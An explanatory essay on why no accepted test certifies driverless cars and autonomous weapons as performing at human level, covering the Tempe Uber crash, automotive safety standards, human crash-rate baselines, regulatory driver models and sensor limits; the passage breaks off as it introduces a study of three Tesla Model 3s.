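# Why no accepted test certifies that driverless cars and autonomous weapons perform as well as humans

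## What a certificate would have to prove

Certification is a formal finding, before a machine goes into use, that it meets a stated standard. Aircraft parts and car brakes go through some form of it. Driverless cars and weapons that pick out their own targets are harder to certify because part of their job is to recognise things, which people do without being able to write down how. Passengers, soldiers and bystanders would still like to know in advance whether the machine does the job as well as a person.

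Mary "Missy" Cummings, an engineering professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, distinguishes automation from autonomy in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an essay for the magazine *Technology and Society*. Much of the public argument confuses the two. An automated system follows clear, repeatable rules on unambiguous sensor data. An autonomous system takes in data about an unstructured world, generates alternatives and chooses among them under uncertainty. Most real machines fall somewhere in between. The US Air Force's Global Hawk drone flies largely by fixed rules, and uses a little autonomy only when it loses its radio link and has to land itself at an emergency airfield. The Tomahawk cruise missile navigates by a stored digital map, without machine learning, and Cummings rates it as far more accurate than a pilot against buildings and bridges. The difficulty with certification therefore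 arises only where the machine has to interpret things that nobody mapped beforehand.

### From sensor to action

Engineers usually divide an autonomous system into perception and planning. Perception turns sensor data into a description of what is present and where. Planning predicts what others will do and chooses the system's next action. A crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 shows how an observation passes through both. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in 2019 from the car's data.

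The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with a driving system still in development. It had eleven cameras, eight radars and a lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing laser reflections. Shortly before 10 p.m., it was travelling at 44 mph with a human operator in the driver's seat when a woman pushing a bicycle began crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | Label from perception | Predicted path |
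|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and unknown object | switches between the two |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane to the left |
| 1.5 | unknown object | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
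| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, on course for a collision |

The system reported no sensor failure. But whenever the perception software changed the woman's label, the system dropped its record of where she had been, and without that record it could not work out that she was moving. It then assumed the goal typical of the new label. For instance, it expected a bicycle in a lane to continue along that lane. An unknown object had no goal, so the system treated it as stationary. The software never labeled her a pedestrian. Even that label would have helped only if it had lasted for a while, because the design also gave no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk and could infer that they were crossing only from continuous tracking.

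With 1.2 seconds left before impact, the planner detected the woman in the car's path, too close for the car to avoid her even with the maximum braking its design allowed. Uber's engineers, worried about false alarms, had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency manoeuvre. After the pause, the car sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually. The operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph and killed her.

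Planning can also fail when an object is in plain view. *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) describes a driverless shuttle behind a tractor-trailer that was slowly backing up to make room. The truck driver expected the shuttle to back up too, as a human driver would have. The shuttle had no rule for the situation and no reverse gear, and the two collided.

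Uber had confined its system to an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. In Tempe, the domain covered premapped routes at speeds up to 45 mph, excluded highways and heavy rain or snow, and did not restrict lighting conditions. A woman crossing mid-block at night fell within this domain, but the designers had made no provision for such a crossing.

### Requirements, parts, tests

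Conventional car software has an established process for showing that it is safe, which Salay and Czarnecki (2018) describe in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*. The process follows ISO 26262, the international standard for malfunctions in a car's electrical and electronic systems. Engineers first list hazards, meaning events or states that could cause a crash, such as following another vehicle too closely. They grade each hazard by risk, from A to D, and write a safety goal to mitigate it. They then refine the goal into functional requirements, those into technical requirements, and those into requirements for individual pieces of hardware and software. Testing runs in the opposite order, starting with each part against its own requirement, then the assembled parts, then the vehicle. The result is a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that links every hazard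 to the code that deals with it.

Suppose one of those low-level requirements is that the brake controller must ignore any command without a valid checksum. A tester can send it a few thousand bad commands and see what it does, but the requirement covers all bad commands, so a reviewer can also read the code to check whether it would ignore every one. The standard does not require anyone to measure how often the finished software errs. It is based on the premise that sufficiently rigorous development reduces the remaining risk to an acceptable level.

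The Tempe car had no malfunction of the kind that ISO 26262 covers. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers harm caused by the limits of sensors or algorithms in systems that work as designed. When it was still a draft, Salay and Czarnecki found that it treated these limits at the level of the whole vehicle and included little about how to develop the software.

### The missing specification

Recognition in these machines is typically a learned function, software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. Engineers show a neural network tens of thousands of labelled images until it associates patterns in the pixels with the label. They use examples because rules can capture human categories only in part. Salay and Czarnecki ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. "An upright figure on two legs" leaves out a wheelchair user, a crouching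 child and quite possibly a woman half hidden behind a bicycle. Without complete rules, testers also have no complete requirement to check the software against.

An "enemy vehicle" is harder to recognise, because appearance only partly determines whether a vehicle is an enemy. In 1994, US F-15 pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters that they took for Iraqi Hinds, killing 26 people. The two types differ in shape, so better recognition might have helped. But a controller on a radar aircraft had given the Black Hawks permission to be there, and a colleague on the same aircraft, who was talking to the fighters, did not know this. An image of the helicopters could not have shown that they had permission. Cummings therefore splits target identification into a layer where people decide that a target is legitimate and a layer where the weapon's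 design has to find it. This leaves the weapon less to do, but it must still recognise, say, a particular kind of truck in any position.

Salay and Czarnecki reject the idea that the training set can serve as the specification, and I think they are right as a matter of logic. A specification makes a claim about every possible input, while a training set covers only the examples in it. Those examples may be unrepresentative, or include too few of the rare cases that kill people. The world may also change after the data is collected, which is one form of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a learned function was trained on and those it meets in use.

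 Nor does training amount to verification, since the finished model fits its examples by construction.

Salay and Czarnecki also put a number on the loss. For each verification and testing method in ISO 26262 they judged whether it would still apply, gave it a weight of 1 if the standard recommends it and 2 if the standard highly recommends it, and computed the weighted share that survives:

S(a) = Σ C(m)·R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

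Here C(m) is 1 if method m still applies and 0 if it does not, and R(m, a) is its weight at risk grade a. Averaged over the four grades, software that people can read but that has no specification keeps 0.50 of the verification methods and 0.52 of the testing methods. Software that has a specification but that people cannot read, the usual case for a neural network, keeps 0.26 of verification and 0.97 of testing. These scores count methods on a list and do not measure how much less safe the product is. A certifier therefore has to rely on testing for a neural network, and a missing specification weakens that testing.

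A single network that turns raw sensor data directly into steering commands is even harder to certify. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, point out that it has no separate perception part to test, and that retraining it on slightly different data can arbitrarily change whatever structure emerges inside it. For less extreme designs, they suggest partial specifications, such as that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall. The software can then discard any taller "pedestrian" as a false detection. This rule is sound, but it can't catch pedestrians the system fails to detect.

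A more ambitious fix bases the specification on human performance. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) started from the rule that if a change to an image doesn't affect a person's decision, it shouldn't affect the machine's either. They degraded photographs in eight ways, including frost, blur and brightness, and asked about 2,000 participants to recognise cars in them. They scored how much each change degraded the picture, from 0 to 1. For frost, human accuracy stayed steady up to a score of 0.84, so they required that a model's accuracy on images anywhere in that range not drop below its accuracy on clean images. A computer can check this automatically.

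None of the 13 image classifiers tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. Some came close. ResNet50, a widely used network, needed 0.9957 on frosted images and reached 0.9907. Testable requirements therefore exist, at least for still photographs of cars. But the requirement is relative, so a model that performs equally poorly on clean and frosted images would satisfy it. The method also still needs people to label what the clean images show.

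Newer standards have not solved this problem. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) explains that under ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, engineers derive safety requirements from sources such as a definition of the possible inputs and the desired safety properties. How to verify and quantify those requirements in practice is still an open question, according to *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026). *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) had already drawn the general conclusion for ISO 26262 that full verification requires a full specification.

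### Three readings of one claim

Who makes the finding depends on the product and the country. Under type approval, an authority examines a vehicle type before sale, and the first United Nations regulations for fully driverless systems now apply to that process. In the United States, car makers certify their own vehicles against federal standards. Defence ministries test and review weapons internally, which the United States does under a Pentagon directive.

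Cummings's claim applies to all of these. She wrote in 2019 that the problem of proving that an autonomous system can outperform a human at a complex safety-critical task "has not been solved for either military ...". This was because such systems reason probabilistically, often through networks whose workings nobody can inspect, and engineers do not know how to predict when the systems will misidentify something. She proposed "meaningful human certification" to replace the demand that a person keep control of each weapon.

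Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI*, renews the call, asking governments, NATO and the United Nations to develop specific testing protocols that use physical test ranges as well as simulation. She adds that claims of better-than-human driving are false, because remote operators assist every driverless fleet. That inference goes too far. With remote assistance, the comparison is between a human driver and the car together with its remote operators, and a certifier could in principle assess that combination.

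Her 2019 sentence can mean at least three things, and different evidence bears on each.

1. No method exists at all. Nobody can gather evidence before deployment that bears on whether the machine matches a person. One working method would refute this, even on a narrow task, and the experiment by Hu and colleagues comes close to being one.
2. No method has general acceptance. Engineers have methods, but regulators, manufacturers and independent experts do not agree that success shows human-level performance. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) supports a version of this for cars, reporting that the industry lacks standardised procedures for arguing that AI-based perception is safe.
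3. No test has a pass mark. Authorities might accept a procedure, such as an audited safety case, and still have no test with a fixed line that separates human-level systems from the rest.

The American position in 2026 fits the pass-mark reading well. Land Line's *Senate committee stresses need for autonomous framework* (2026) reported in February that federal safety standards for autonomous vehicles did not yet exist. Stillman's *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* reported that in July the head of the US road safety regulator, Jonathan Morrison, described plans for tests of "behavioral competencies" that would let a manufacturer know with certainty whether a vehicle complies. The agency had not yet sought public comment. Once finished, such a test would show that a vehicle met the regulator's standard, but someone would still have to show that the standard was set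 at human level.

Cummings's recent writing suggests that she does not hold the literal "no method" view. She asks governments to develop protocols, which makes sense only if useful protocols are possible.

### What the certificate has to fix

A certificate of human-level performance is a comparison, so it has no definite meaning until someone specifies the human benchmark, the range of conditions and the degree of confidence. Hu and colleagues could specify all three because their task was small. The benchmark was their participants' performance, the conditions were eight kinds of image change within measured limits, and the degree of confidence was 95%.

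Each choice is harder on the road. The human benchmark could be the average driver, counting drunk and distracted drivers, or an attentive and competent one. The Tempe operator was a human driver too, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive person would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The range of conditions has to cover what people do inside the operational design domain, as well as its speeds and weather, or pedestrians crossing mid-block will be left out again. Uber's test cars had driven that Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. To establish confidence, a certifier would need to state what failure rate such a record rules out, and with what chance of being wrong.

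## How well humans perform, and which human to compare with

Judging a machine's failure rate requires a human rate to compare it with. Most figures for American drivers come from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes In 2024* (2026) lists 39,254 deaths over 3.29 trillion vehicle miles. That is 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles, or one death every 84 million miles. Crashes injured about 74 people per 100 million miles.

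Crash rates vary far more, because they depend on how bad a crash has to be before anyone counts it. NHTSA's *Overview of the 2024 Crash Investigation Sampling System* (2025) estimates how many crashes ended with a towed passenger vehicle or an injured person outside a vehicle. The National Safety Council, a non-profit safety organisation, also estimates the crashes that nobody reported to the police. Dividing each count by the miles driven gives these rates:

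| Kind of crash, 2024 | Number | Per 100 million miles | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal | 36,297 | 1.1 | 91 million |
| Injury, not fatal | 1.68 million | 51 | 2.0 million |
| Towed vehicle, or injured person outside a vehicle | 2.88 million | 87 | 1.1 million |
| Any that police recorded | 6.18 million | 188 | 530,000 |
| Any, including unreported | 13.1 million | 398 | 250,000 |

Under-reporting alone accounts for a twofold difference between the last two rows. A driverless fleet that logged every scrape would therefore look about twice as bad as it should when compared with the police figures.

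Many crashes also involve more than one vehicle. The 6.18 million police-reported crashes involved about 10.9 million vehicles, so although there was one crash for every 530,000 miles driven, the average vehicle was in a crash every 300,000 miles. A fleet operator counts how many of its own vehicles crashed, so the 300,000-mile figure is the right comparison. Compared with the 530,000-mile figure, a fleet exactly as safe as the average would seem to crash 77% too often.

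Even the number of deaths depends on the source. The Council's figure for 2024 is 42,789, about 9% above NHTSA's, partly because it includes people who die up to a year after a crash, while NHTSA counts only deaths within 30 days.

### What moves the average

The average changes from year to year. It was 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles in 2023. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* gives an estimate of 1.10 for 2025, and its *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives 1.02 for the first half of 2026. A driverless car 10% safer than the average driver of 2023 would therefore have been slightly worse than the average driver of 2025.

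The type of road matters more. Rural areas had 31% of the miles driven in 2024 and 41% of the deaths (NHTSA, 2026), which makes them about one and a half times as deadly per mile as urban areas. The gap is wider between finer categories of road. A federal table, *Fatality Rates by Functional Class (2007)*, lists 0.58 deaths per 100 million miles on urban interstates and 3.18 on rural local roads. Those figures are old, but in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) still report a roughly fivefold difference in Pennsylvania between the safest type of road and the most dangerous.

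If a robotaxi company that operates only in cities recorded 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, it could truthfully claim to beat the national average for 2024. But it would still do worse than urban drivers, whose rate is about 1.0.

In 2024, 30% of deaths were in crashes involving an alcohol-impaired driver, which NHTSA defines as one with a blood alcohol level of 0.08 or more. Without those deaths, the death rate falls from 1.19 to 0.83. The true rate for sober driving is a little higher, because the total still includes the miles that drunk drivers covered. Crashes involving speeding accounted for 29% of deaths, and crashes involving distraction for 8%. These groups overlap, so subtracting all three would count some deaths twice. NHTSA's figures imply that about 68% of the car and light-truck drivers in fatal crashes were neither drunk nor speeding, though many of them were presumably hit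 by someone who was.

### Candidate drivers

Data exist for the average driver, at least. There is also a decent argument for using the average of all drivers, including drunk ones, as the benchmark. Some robotaxi trips replace a drive home from a bar, and if the aim is fewer road deaths, the deaths those trips prevent ought to count. But a sober commuter deciding whether to ride in a robotaxi learns little from a comparison that includes drunk drivers. Koopman and Widen treat excluding drunk drivers as a policy choice, which seems right because crash data could not settle it.

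In 2024, researchers at Waymo, the robotaxi company, proposed a stricter reference called NIEON, a non-impaired road user with eyes on the conflict. It models how fast such a person responds in a given situation, but does not estimate how often such a person gets into trouble. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) explains that the simulated driver has expectations about what other road users will do and revises them when something surprising happens. Its response time therefore depends on how the situation unfolds. If a manufacturer judges its cars against a driver model that its own staff designed, outsiders have good reason to check the design.

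Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the standard in words, as that of a careful and competent human driver. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) interprets "careful" as noticing risk in good time and "competent" as excellent driving ability, which only critical situations fully reveal. A driver can have one quality without the other. An overcautious driver holds up traffic, while a driver with ordinary skills may be too poor a reference in critical situations. Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, criticise simulated tests for mostly checking whether a system avoids collisions. They propose scoring its driving behaviour more broadly, in single scenarios and in aggregate, and continuing to do so after deployment.

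Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* (2026), a newsletter article on safety targets, argues that the careful and competent standard is too low because human driving killed more than 40,000 Americans in 2023. This confuses two benchmarks, because the death toll reflects all drivers, including drunk drivers. A careful and competent driver would have a better record, though the national statistics don't show how much better.

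### A driver written as equations

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car along a highway, and sets the expectation that they reduce risk at least as well as a competent and careful human driver could. An annex contains two mathematical models of such a driver, which are meant to make this standard computable. The models can brake but not steer. Regulators can use them as guidance on which collisions a person could have prevented when another car cuts in, when the car ahead swerves away and reveals a slower one, or when the car ahead brakes.

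One of these driver models uses fixed thresholds. In a cut-in, it treats sideways movement of up to 0.375 metres from the middle of the neighbouring lane as ordinary wandering. Once the other car goes further, the simulated driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to move to the brake. It then brakes only if the cars are less than two seconds from colliding at their current speeds, and it takes a further 0.6 seconds to reach full braking of 7.6 m/s².

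The simulated driver's delay is always 1.15 seconds, however abruptly the other car moves. If a car 1.8 metres wide drifts sideways at 0.4 metres per second in a lane 3.5 metres wide, it has almost reached the lane marking by the time the simulated driver can brake. At 1.2 metres per second, half of the car is already over the marking.

The other model uses fuzzy logic, so it grades danger on a scale instead of switching at a threshold. It predicts the paths of both cars and calculates two scores between 0 and 1, one for whether the situation calls for defensive driving and one for whether a collision is imminent. Braking rises with the defensive score up to a comfortable 4 m/s². If the imminent-collision score is above zero, braking can reach 6 m/s².

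Olleja and colleagues tested what these models do when a crash is close. The only earlier published check they could find used drone footage of everyday highway traffic. They took their cases from SHRP2, an American study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers driving on public roads for up to three years. They and an earlier project narrowed 685 recorded conflicts to 38 near-crashes in which a slower car cut in and the driver braked. They left out drivers who were distracted or steered away, since the models do neither.

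For each event, the researchers reconstructed the other car's path from video, frame by frame. They then removed the real driver's braking and kept that driver's car at a constant speed until each model braked. With no reaction, 24 of the 38 events ended in a collision.

| Compared with the real driver | Fixed-threshold model | Fuzzy model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later, no crash | 24 | 10 |
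| Braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Never braked (no crash) | 4 | 0 |
| Median difference in timing | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |

The three crashes happened when the other car moved sideways relatively fast, which is when a fixed delay does the most harm. The real drivers paid attention to early signs. In 63% of events they braked while the other car was still wholly in its own lane, compared with 35% for the fixed-threshold model.

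The comparison somewhat favors the humans, because a near-crash is by definition an event where the human avoided a crash. A model exactly as good as people, tested only on their successes, could only tie or do worse. Olleja and colleagues themselves want future tests to include crashes. But only three of the original 685 conflicts were crashes, so leaving them out can't have helped the humans much. Even allowing that the 685 included milder events, a model that crashes in 3 of 38 events looks worse than ordinary attentive drivers, and it certainly doesn't look careful and competent.

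The fuzzy model is harder to judge. It braked 0.7 seconds earlier than the drivers in the sample, but that is not necessarily a fault, because those drivers were young (66% were under 35) and a careful driver might well brake before they did. Its reactions to cars that posed no threat are stronger evidence of a fault. In one event it braked for a car two lanes away, and in the drone footage it often reacted to cars that never crossed the lane marking. The model may avoid a collision only because it slowed down for a wobble that no sensible person would react to. A regulator relying on it could then call a crash preventable when no human would have prevented it.

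The regulation's two models of the same driver are wrong in opposite directions. A lane-keeping system that matches the fixed-threshold model could crash where people don't. One that matches the fuzzy model could brake so often that it is a nuisance, or a hazard to the cars behind. Olleja and colleagues suggest adding a measure of urgency, such as the other car's sideways speed.

Better driver models may be on the way. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) compares a newer model with human data in three scenarios. The data include brake response times from earlier experiments and results from a British driving-simulator study in which another vehicle strays into the driver's lane. The researchers adjusted one set of parameters by hand to fit people's behaviour in two of the scenarios. A good fit there shows that the model can reproduce human behaviour,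 but a certifier would need evidence that it can also predict how people behave in conflicts it was not fitted to.

### How safe is safe enough

Suppose the human baseline were settled. There would still be a dispute about how far above it a machine should have to be.

The most modest target is to do no worse than people overall. A German government ethics commission said in 2017 that licensing automated systems is justified only if they are expected to cause less harm than human driving. Engineers call this a positive risk balance. Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a lawyer, accept it as necessary but argue that it isn't enough.

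They also argue that a fair test has to compare the driving computer with humans driving equally well-equipped cars. Suppose new driverless cars have 10% fewer deaths than the human average, and all of the improvement comes from automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. The computer could be worse than a person driving the same new car, and the overall death figures would not show it. They call this a risk subsidy.

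A comparison of total deaths leaves out who gets hurt. A technology could save 900 lives on balance by saving 1,000 people inside cars and killing 100 more pedestrians, who never agreed to the trade. A 2020 European Commission report recommended that no category of road user should face more risk than before. Koopman and Widen add that people may reject a system whose victims died because it broke traffic rules, even if total deaths fall. In one of their hypothetical fleets, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but cars rolling through stop signs cause all the remaining ones.

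Others want driverless cars to be much safer than human drivers. According to Koopman and Widen, Liu and colleagues found in 2018 that people might tolerate driverless cars that were four to five times as safe, but would broadly accept them only if they were something like a hundred times as safe. Risk can differ by a factor of four or five between roads, so a fleet could appear four to five times as safe as human drivers merely by driving on safer roads.

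In June 2026 Families for Safe Streets, an American organisation founded by people whose relatives had been killed or seriously injured in crashes, proposed two requirements for driverless cars before full commercial deployment. They would have to be ten times safer than humans on average, counting deaths, injuries and crashes, and no worse than humans in any single operational design domain. Changing Lanes, whose author contributed to the proposal and endorses it, argues that Waymo shows the tenfold requirement is achievable. Not all the figures quoted in support meet that requirement, since an 82% reduction in injury crashes is a 5.6-fold improvement.

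The same review points out a worse problem with the floor, which is that deaths are too rare to measure it in a small domain. Average human drivers would be expected to kill 0.06 people over five million miles. If a fleet had driven that far in one small domain, a single death would put it at 17 times the human rate, and that death might be bad luck. The review suggests judging each domain by more common events instead, such as injuries, insurance claims and illegal passing of stopped school buses, with minimum sample sizes agreed in advance. That would make the floor measurable, but it wouldn't fully answer Koopman and Widen, because a fleet could be no worse than humans in every domain and still be worse for cyclists in all of them. The Families' proposal partly addresses this by requiring vehicles to detect people equally well whatever their skin tone, age or body type, and whether or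 not they use a mobility device.

One argument against all such margins is that delaying deployment causes deaths. Kalra and Groves, at the research organisation RAND, modelled deployment policies in 2017 and found that introducing cars only somewhat better than humans saved more lives over thirty years than waiting for cars 75% or 90% better. Their work popularised the idea that a 10% improvement is enough.

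If driverless cars had done 1% of American driving in 2024, being 10% safer than human drivers would have saved about 39 lives, and being ten times safer about 350. If they had done all of it, the savings would have been about 3,900 and 35,000 lives. Because the early savings are small, the case for moving quickly rests mainly on early deployment making the cars improve or spread sooner. If it does, a high safety bar would delay those gains and lead to many avoidable deaths. But if a run of bad early crashes turns the public against the technology, as Koopman and Widen fear, a low bar could cause the delay instead.

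The Families' proposal tries to avoid the choice by letting weaker systems operate under supervision, with twice and four times human safety as example thresholds. This narrows the disagreement but doesn't end it, because a car 10% safer than people would meet neither threshold. A 10% margin is also hard to use in practice because the human rate is both changing and uncertain. NHTSA's death rate fell by 13% between 2023 and 2025 with very little contribution from driverless cars. For the first half of 2026, the National Safety Council's estimate of deaths is 10% above NHTSA's, according to Land Line's *Traffic fatalities fall, but some states buck the trend* (2026). A regulator who wants to use a 10% margin must first measure the human rate more precisely.

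### Misidentification in combat

No statistics like these exist for weapons. Most of what we know about human error in targeting comes from investigations of disasters, such as the one on 14 April 1994, when F-15 pilots shot down Black Hawk helicopters. The pilots were there to stop Iraqi attacks on Kurds, and the helicopters were carrying Kurdish personnel along with American, French, British and Turkish commanders.

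One government investigation attributed the accident to 130 human errors, according to Cummings's essay in Technology and Society. This complicates any human benchmark, because the pilots were only one part of the system that failed, and an autonomous weapon would have replaced only the pilots.

Cummings blames time pressure for many of these errors. When a target is moving and looks like a threat, people have little time and tend not to weigh all the evidence. But people also make them with weeks to prepare. In 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists. The bomber hit the coordinates it was given, but planners using faulty maps had supplied the wrong ones for the intended target, a warehouse some 500 yards away.

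Neither case yields an error rate, and Cummings gives none. To calculate one, a defence ministry would need to know how many misidentifications occurred and how many occasions there were for one, and it has poor data on both. The shooting down of allied helicopters or the bombing of an embassy is investigated, but a civilian shot in error may be recorded as an enemy. This is a more serious version of the problem of unreported crashes. A pilot who recognises a friendly aircraft and flies on has made a correct identification, but probably left no record of it. Crashes can be compared with miles driven, but there is no equivalent measure for targeting decisions, so one wrongful shooting could be one error in ten shots or one in ten thousand identifications.

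Measuring human accuracy would be of limited help. The US military has compared human analysts with Project Maven, its image-recognition programme, but labelling objects in imagery is a different task from deciding whether to fire. Identification accuracy alone also doesn't determine how often people fire at the wrong target, because that depends on how many of the possible targets are friendly. Suppose a pilot correctly identifies 95% of friendly aircraft and 95% of hostile ones, in a zone where 99 aircraft in 100 are friendly. Out of 10,000 aircraft, the pilot would wrongly call 495 friendly ones hostile and rightly call 95 hostile ones hostile. If the pilot fired at every aircraft identified as hostile, 84% of those fired at would be friendly. In a zone with equal numbers of each, 5% would be.

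For some tasks the human benchmark is so low that this hardly matters. Cummings notes that people need about half a second to see a problem and act on it, and often can't respond in time to incoming rockets, which is why defensive systems may fire without waiting for a person. For moving targets that appear without warning, she wants proof that a weapon is significantly better than humans in similar circumstances, both at identifying the target and at responding to events within the rules of engagement. She thinks militaries would then be obliged to use it, much as RAND argues for early use of safer cars. To make that comparison, a ministry would have to measure human performance by putting its own crews through the same trials as the weapon, with friendly and civilian targets mixed in at realistic proportions and the controllers on the radio.

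## How light, weather and viewpoint change what machines see

In any trial that compares a machine with a person, the time of day, the weather and the angle of the target change the data that reach the perception software. That software is trained on examples and is dependable only on data that resemble them. People also see worse in glare and rain, but machines often fail under different conditions from people, so human intuition about which conditions are hard is a poor guide to what a certifier should test.

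### What a low sun does to a sensor

When a car drives west in the late afternoon, the camera behind its windshield faces the sun. Each pixel registers light only up to a maximum, usually recorded as 255 on a scale from 0 to 255. The pixels around the sun all reach 255, whatever is in front of the car there, and no software can recover a pedestrian from identical values. The camera can shorten its exposure, but then the pixels in the shaded parts of the scene fall towards 0.

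Sunlight also bounces between the glass surfaces of the lens and the windshield, even when the sun is just outside the frame. This creates lens flare, which adds bright spots that can look like objects and spreads a haze over the rest of the picture. The haze lowers contrast because it adds the same amount of light everywhere. Suppose white lane paint has a brightness of 200 and the asphalt 100. Contrast, measured as the difference divided by the sum, is 100/300, or 0.33. If haze adds 300 to both, contrast falls to 100/900, or 0.11. A wet road can also reflect a low sun ahead like a mirror, making the asphalt as bright as the paint.

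Lost contrast matters because, as Cummings explains, vision software typically breaks an image into edges, the transitions between light and dark. Shadows add more edges. A barrier one metre high casts a shadow one metre long when the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, 2.7 metres long at 20 degrees and 5.7 metres long at 10 degrees. Where the shadow ends on the road, it forms a long straight edge that resembles a lane line.

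Lidar supplies its own light, so it works in the dark, but in daylight its detector has to distinguish the reflected laser pulse from sunlight at the same wavelengths. Filters block most of the sunlight at other wavelengths, but sunlight at the laser's wavelengths still gets through. To avoid false returns, designers can raise the strength at which the detector counts a return as real, but then it misses faint returns from dark or distant objects. The return from a large surface weakens with the square of its distance, so a threshold four times higher halves the range at which the lidar can detect that surface.

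Thermal infrared cameras record the heat that objects give off. On a cold night, a person is much warmer than the road and stands out. On a summer afternoon, the asphalt may be hotter than skin, and the person appears as a cool shape on a warm background. When the two temperatures match, the person nearly disappears from the image. Armies have the same problem with vehicles. A metal hull and the soil around it warm and cool at different speeds, so their temperatures typically cross twice a day.

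Radar works equally well in complete darkness and blinding sun, and loses little performance in rain, snow or fog, according to *Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance* (2021), a study by the American motoring organisation AAA. But radar reveals little detail about an object and cannot detect paint on a flat road, so a car still needs a camera to follow a lane.

### Two passed tests and the gap between them

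Engineers often test a product at two extremes and assume it will work between them. If a bridge carries ten tonnes and forty tonnes, it will carry twenty-five, because stress rises steadily with load.

A system can pass tests at two sun angles without being tested on a harder shadow between them. Suppose a one-metre barrier stands two metres from a lane line and the sun shines straight across the road. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, the barrier's shadow ends a metre short of the line. At 15 degrees, the shadow is 3.7 metres long and covers the whole line, which is dim but intact. At about 27 degrees, the shadow's edge runs exactly along the line. This may be the hardest case for the system, and tests at only 45 and 15 degrees would miss it.

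That failure would at least have a visible cause. A learned function can also fail between two test points for reasons nobody can see, because training fits its output to the examples and leaves the behaviour between them to whatever shape the fitting produced. Let m(θ) be the network's margin when the sun is at height θ, meaning its score for the right label minus its best score for a wrong one. The network is right whenever m is positive. A tester who finds a positive margin at 15 degrees and at 45 still knows nothing for certain about 30, unless there is also a limit L on how much the margin can change per degree. With such a limit, the network is right at every height in between as long as

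m(15°) + m(45°) > 30 · L

If the two margins are 0.4 and 0.5, L has to be below 0.03 per degree. Engineers can work out a limit of this kind for a bridge from the physics of steel, but the limits anyone can prove for a large neural network are usually far too loose to help.

Evidence suggests that the margin can change steeply. Cummings cites researchers who made a classifier mislabel an object by changing a single pixel, and others who put four black and white stickers on a stop sign, which the software then read as a 45 mph speed limit. Because both groups searched for changes that would fool the software, their results show that steep changes in the margin are possible, but not how often ordinary daylight causes them. Finding out would require tests at many sun heights, and every other condition that can vary multiplies the number of tests.

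Changes of viewpoint have the same effect. In *Strike (with) a Pose* (2019), Alcorn and colleagues rendered computer models of familiar objects, including school buses, fire trucks and motor scooters, at random rotations. They showed the images to Inception-v3, a widely used image classifier. It recognised the objects in their usual poses but misclassified them in about 97% of other poses. In a real photograph, it labelled an overturned school bus a snowplow.

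Many of the random rotations behind the 97% figure produced views that no driver will ever have, such as a bus from directly below, so it isn't an error rate for the road. The model is also old. Inception-v3 dates from 2015, and classifiers trained since then on much larger and more varied image collections are more robust. But some unusual poses do occur in traffic, such as Cummings's example of a motorcycle lying on the ground after an accident.

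People handle such cases by using what they expect to see. A driver whose lane line disappears under snow infers where it must run, and one who sees part of a red sign behind a branch still stops. Cummings calls this top-down reasoning and argued in 2021 that machine learning fundamentally lacks it. Her examples don't support "fundamentally", because failures by the networks of the 2010s can't show that no later network will use context well. She is more convincing when she criticizes the usual remedy, which is to collect more examples of the condition that caused the failure and retrain. That may work for that condition, but engineers have to start again with each new sensor and each new unexpected condition.

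### Three Teslas on the same curve

A production car could in principle be free of all this. *Evaluating the Reliability of Tesla Model 3 Driver Assist Functions* (Bauchwitz and Cummings, 2020) examined how consistent one model was, using three Tesla Model 3s of the same year rented from owners in North Carolina. A journal version followed in 2022. The cars had Autopilot, a driver-assistance feature that steers and controls speed but needs a person to supervise it and take over when asked.

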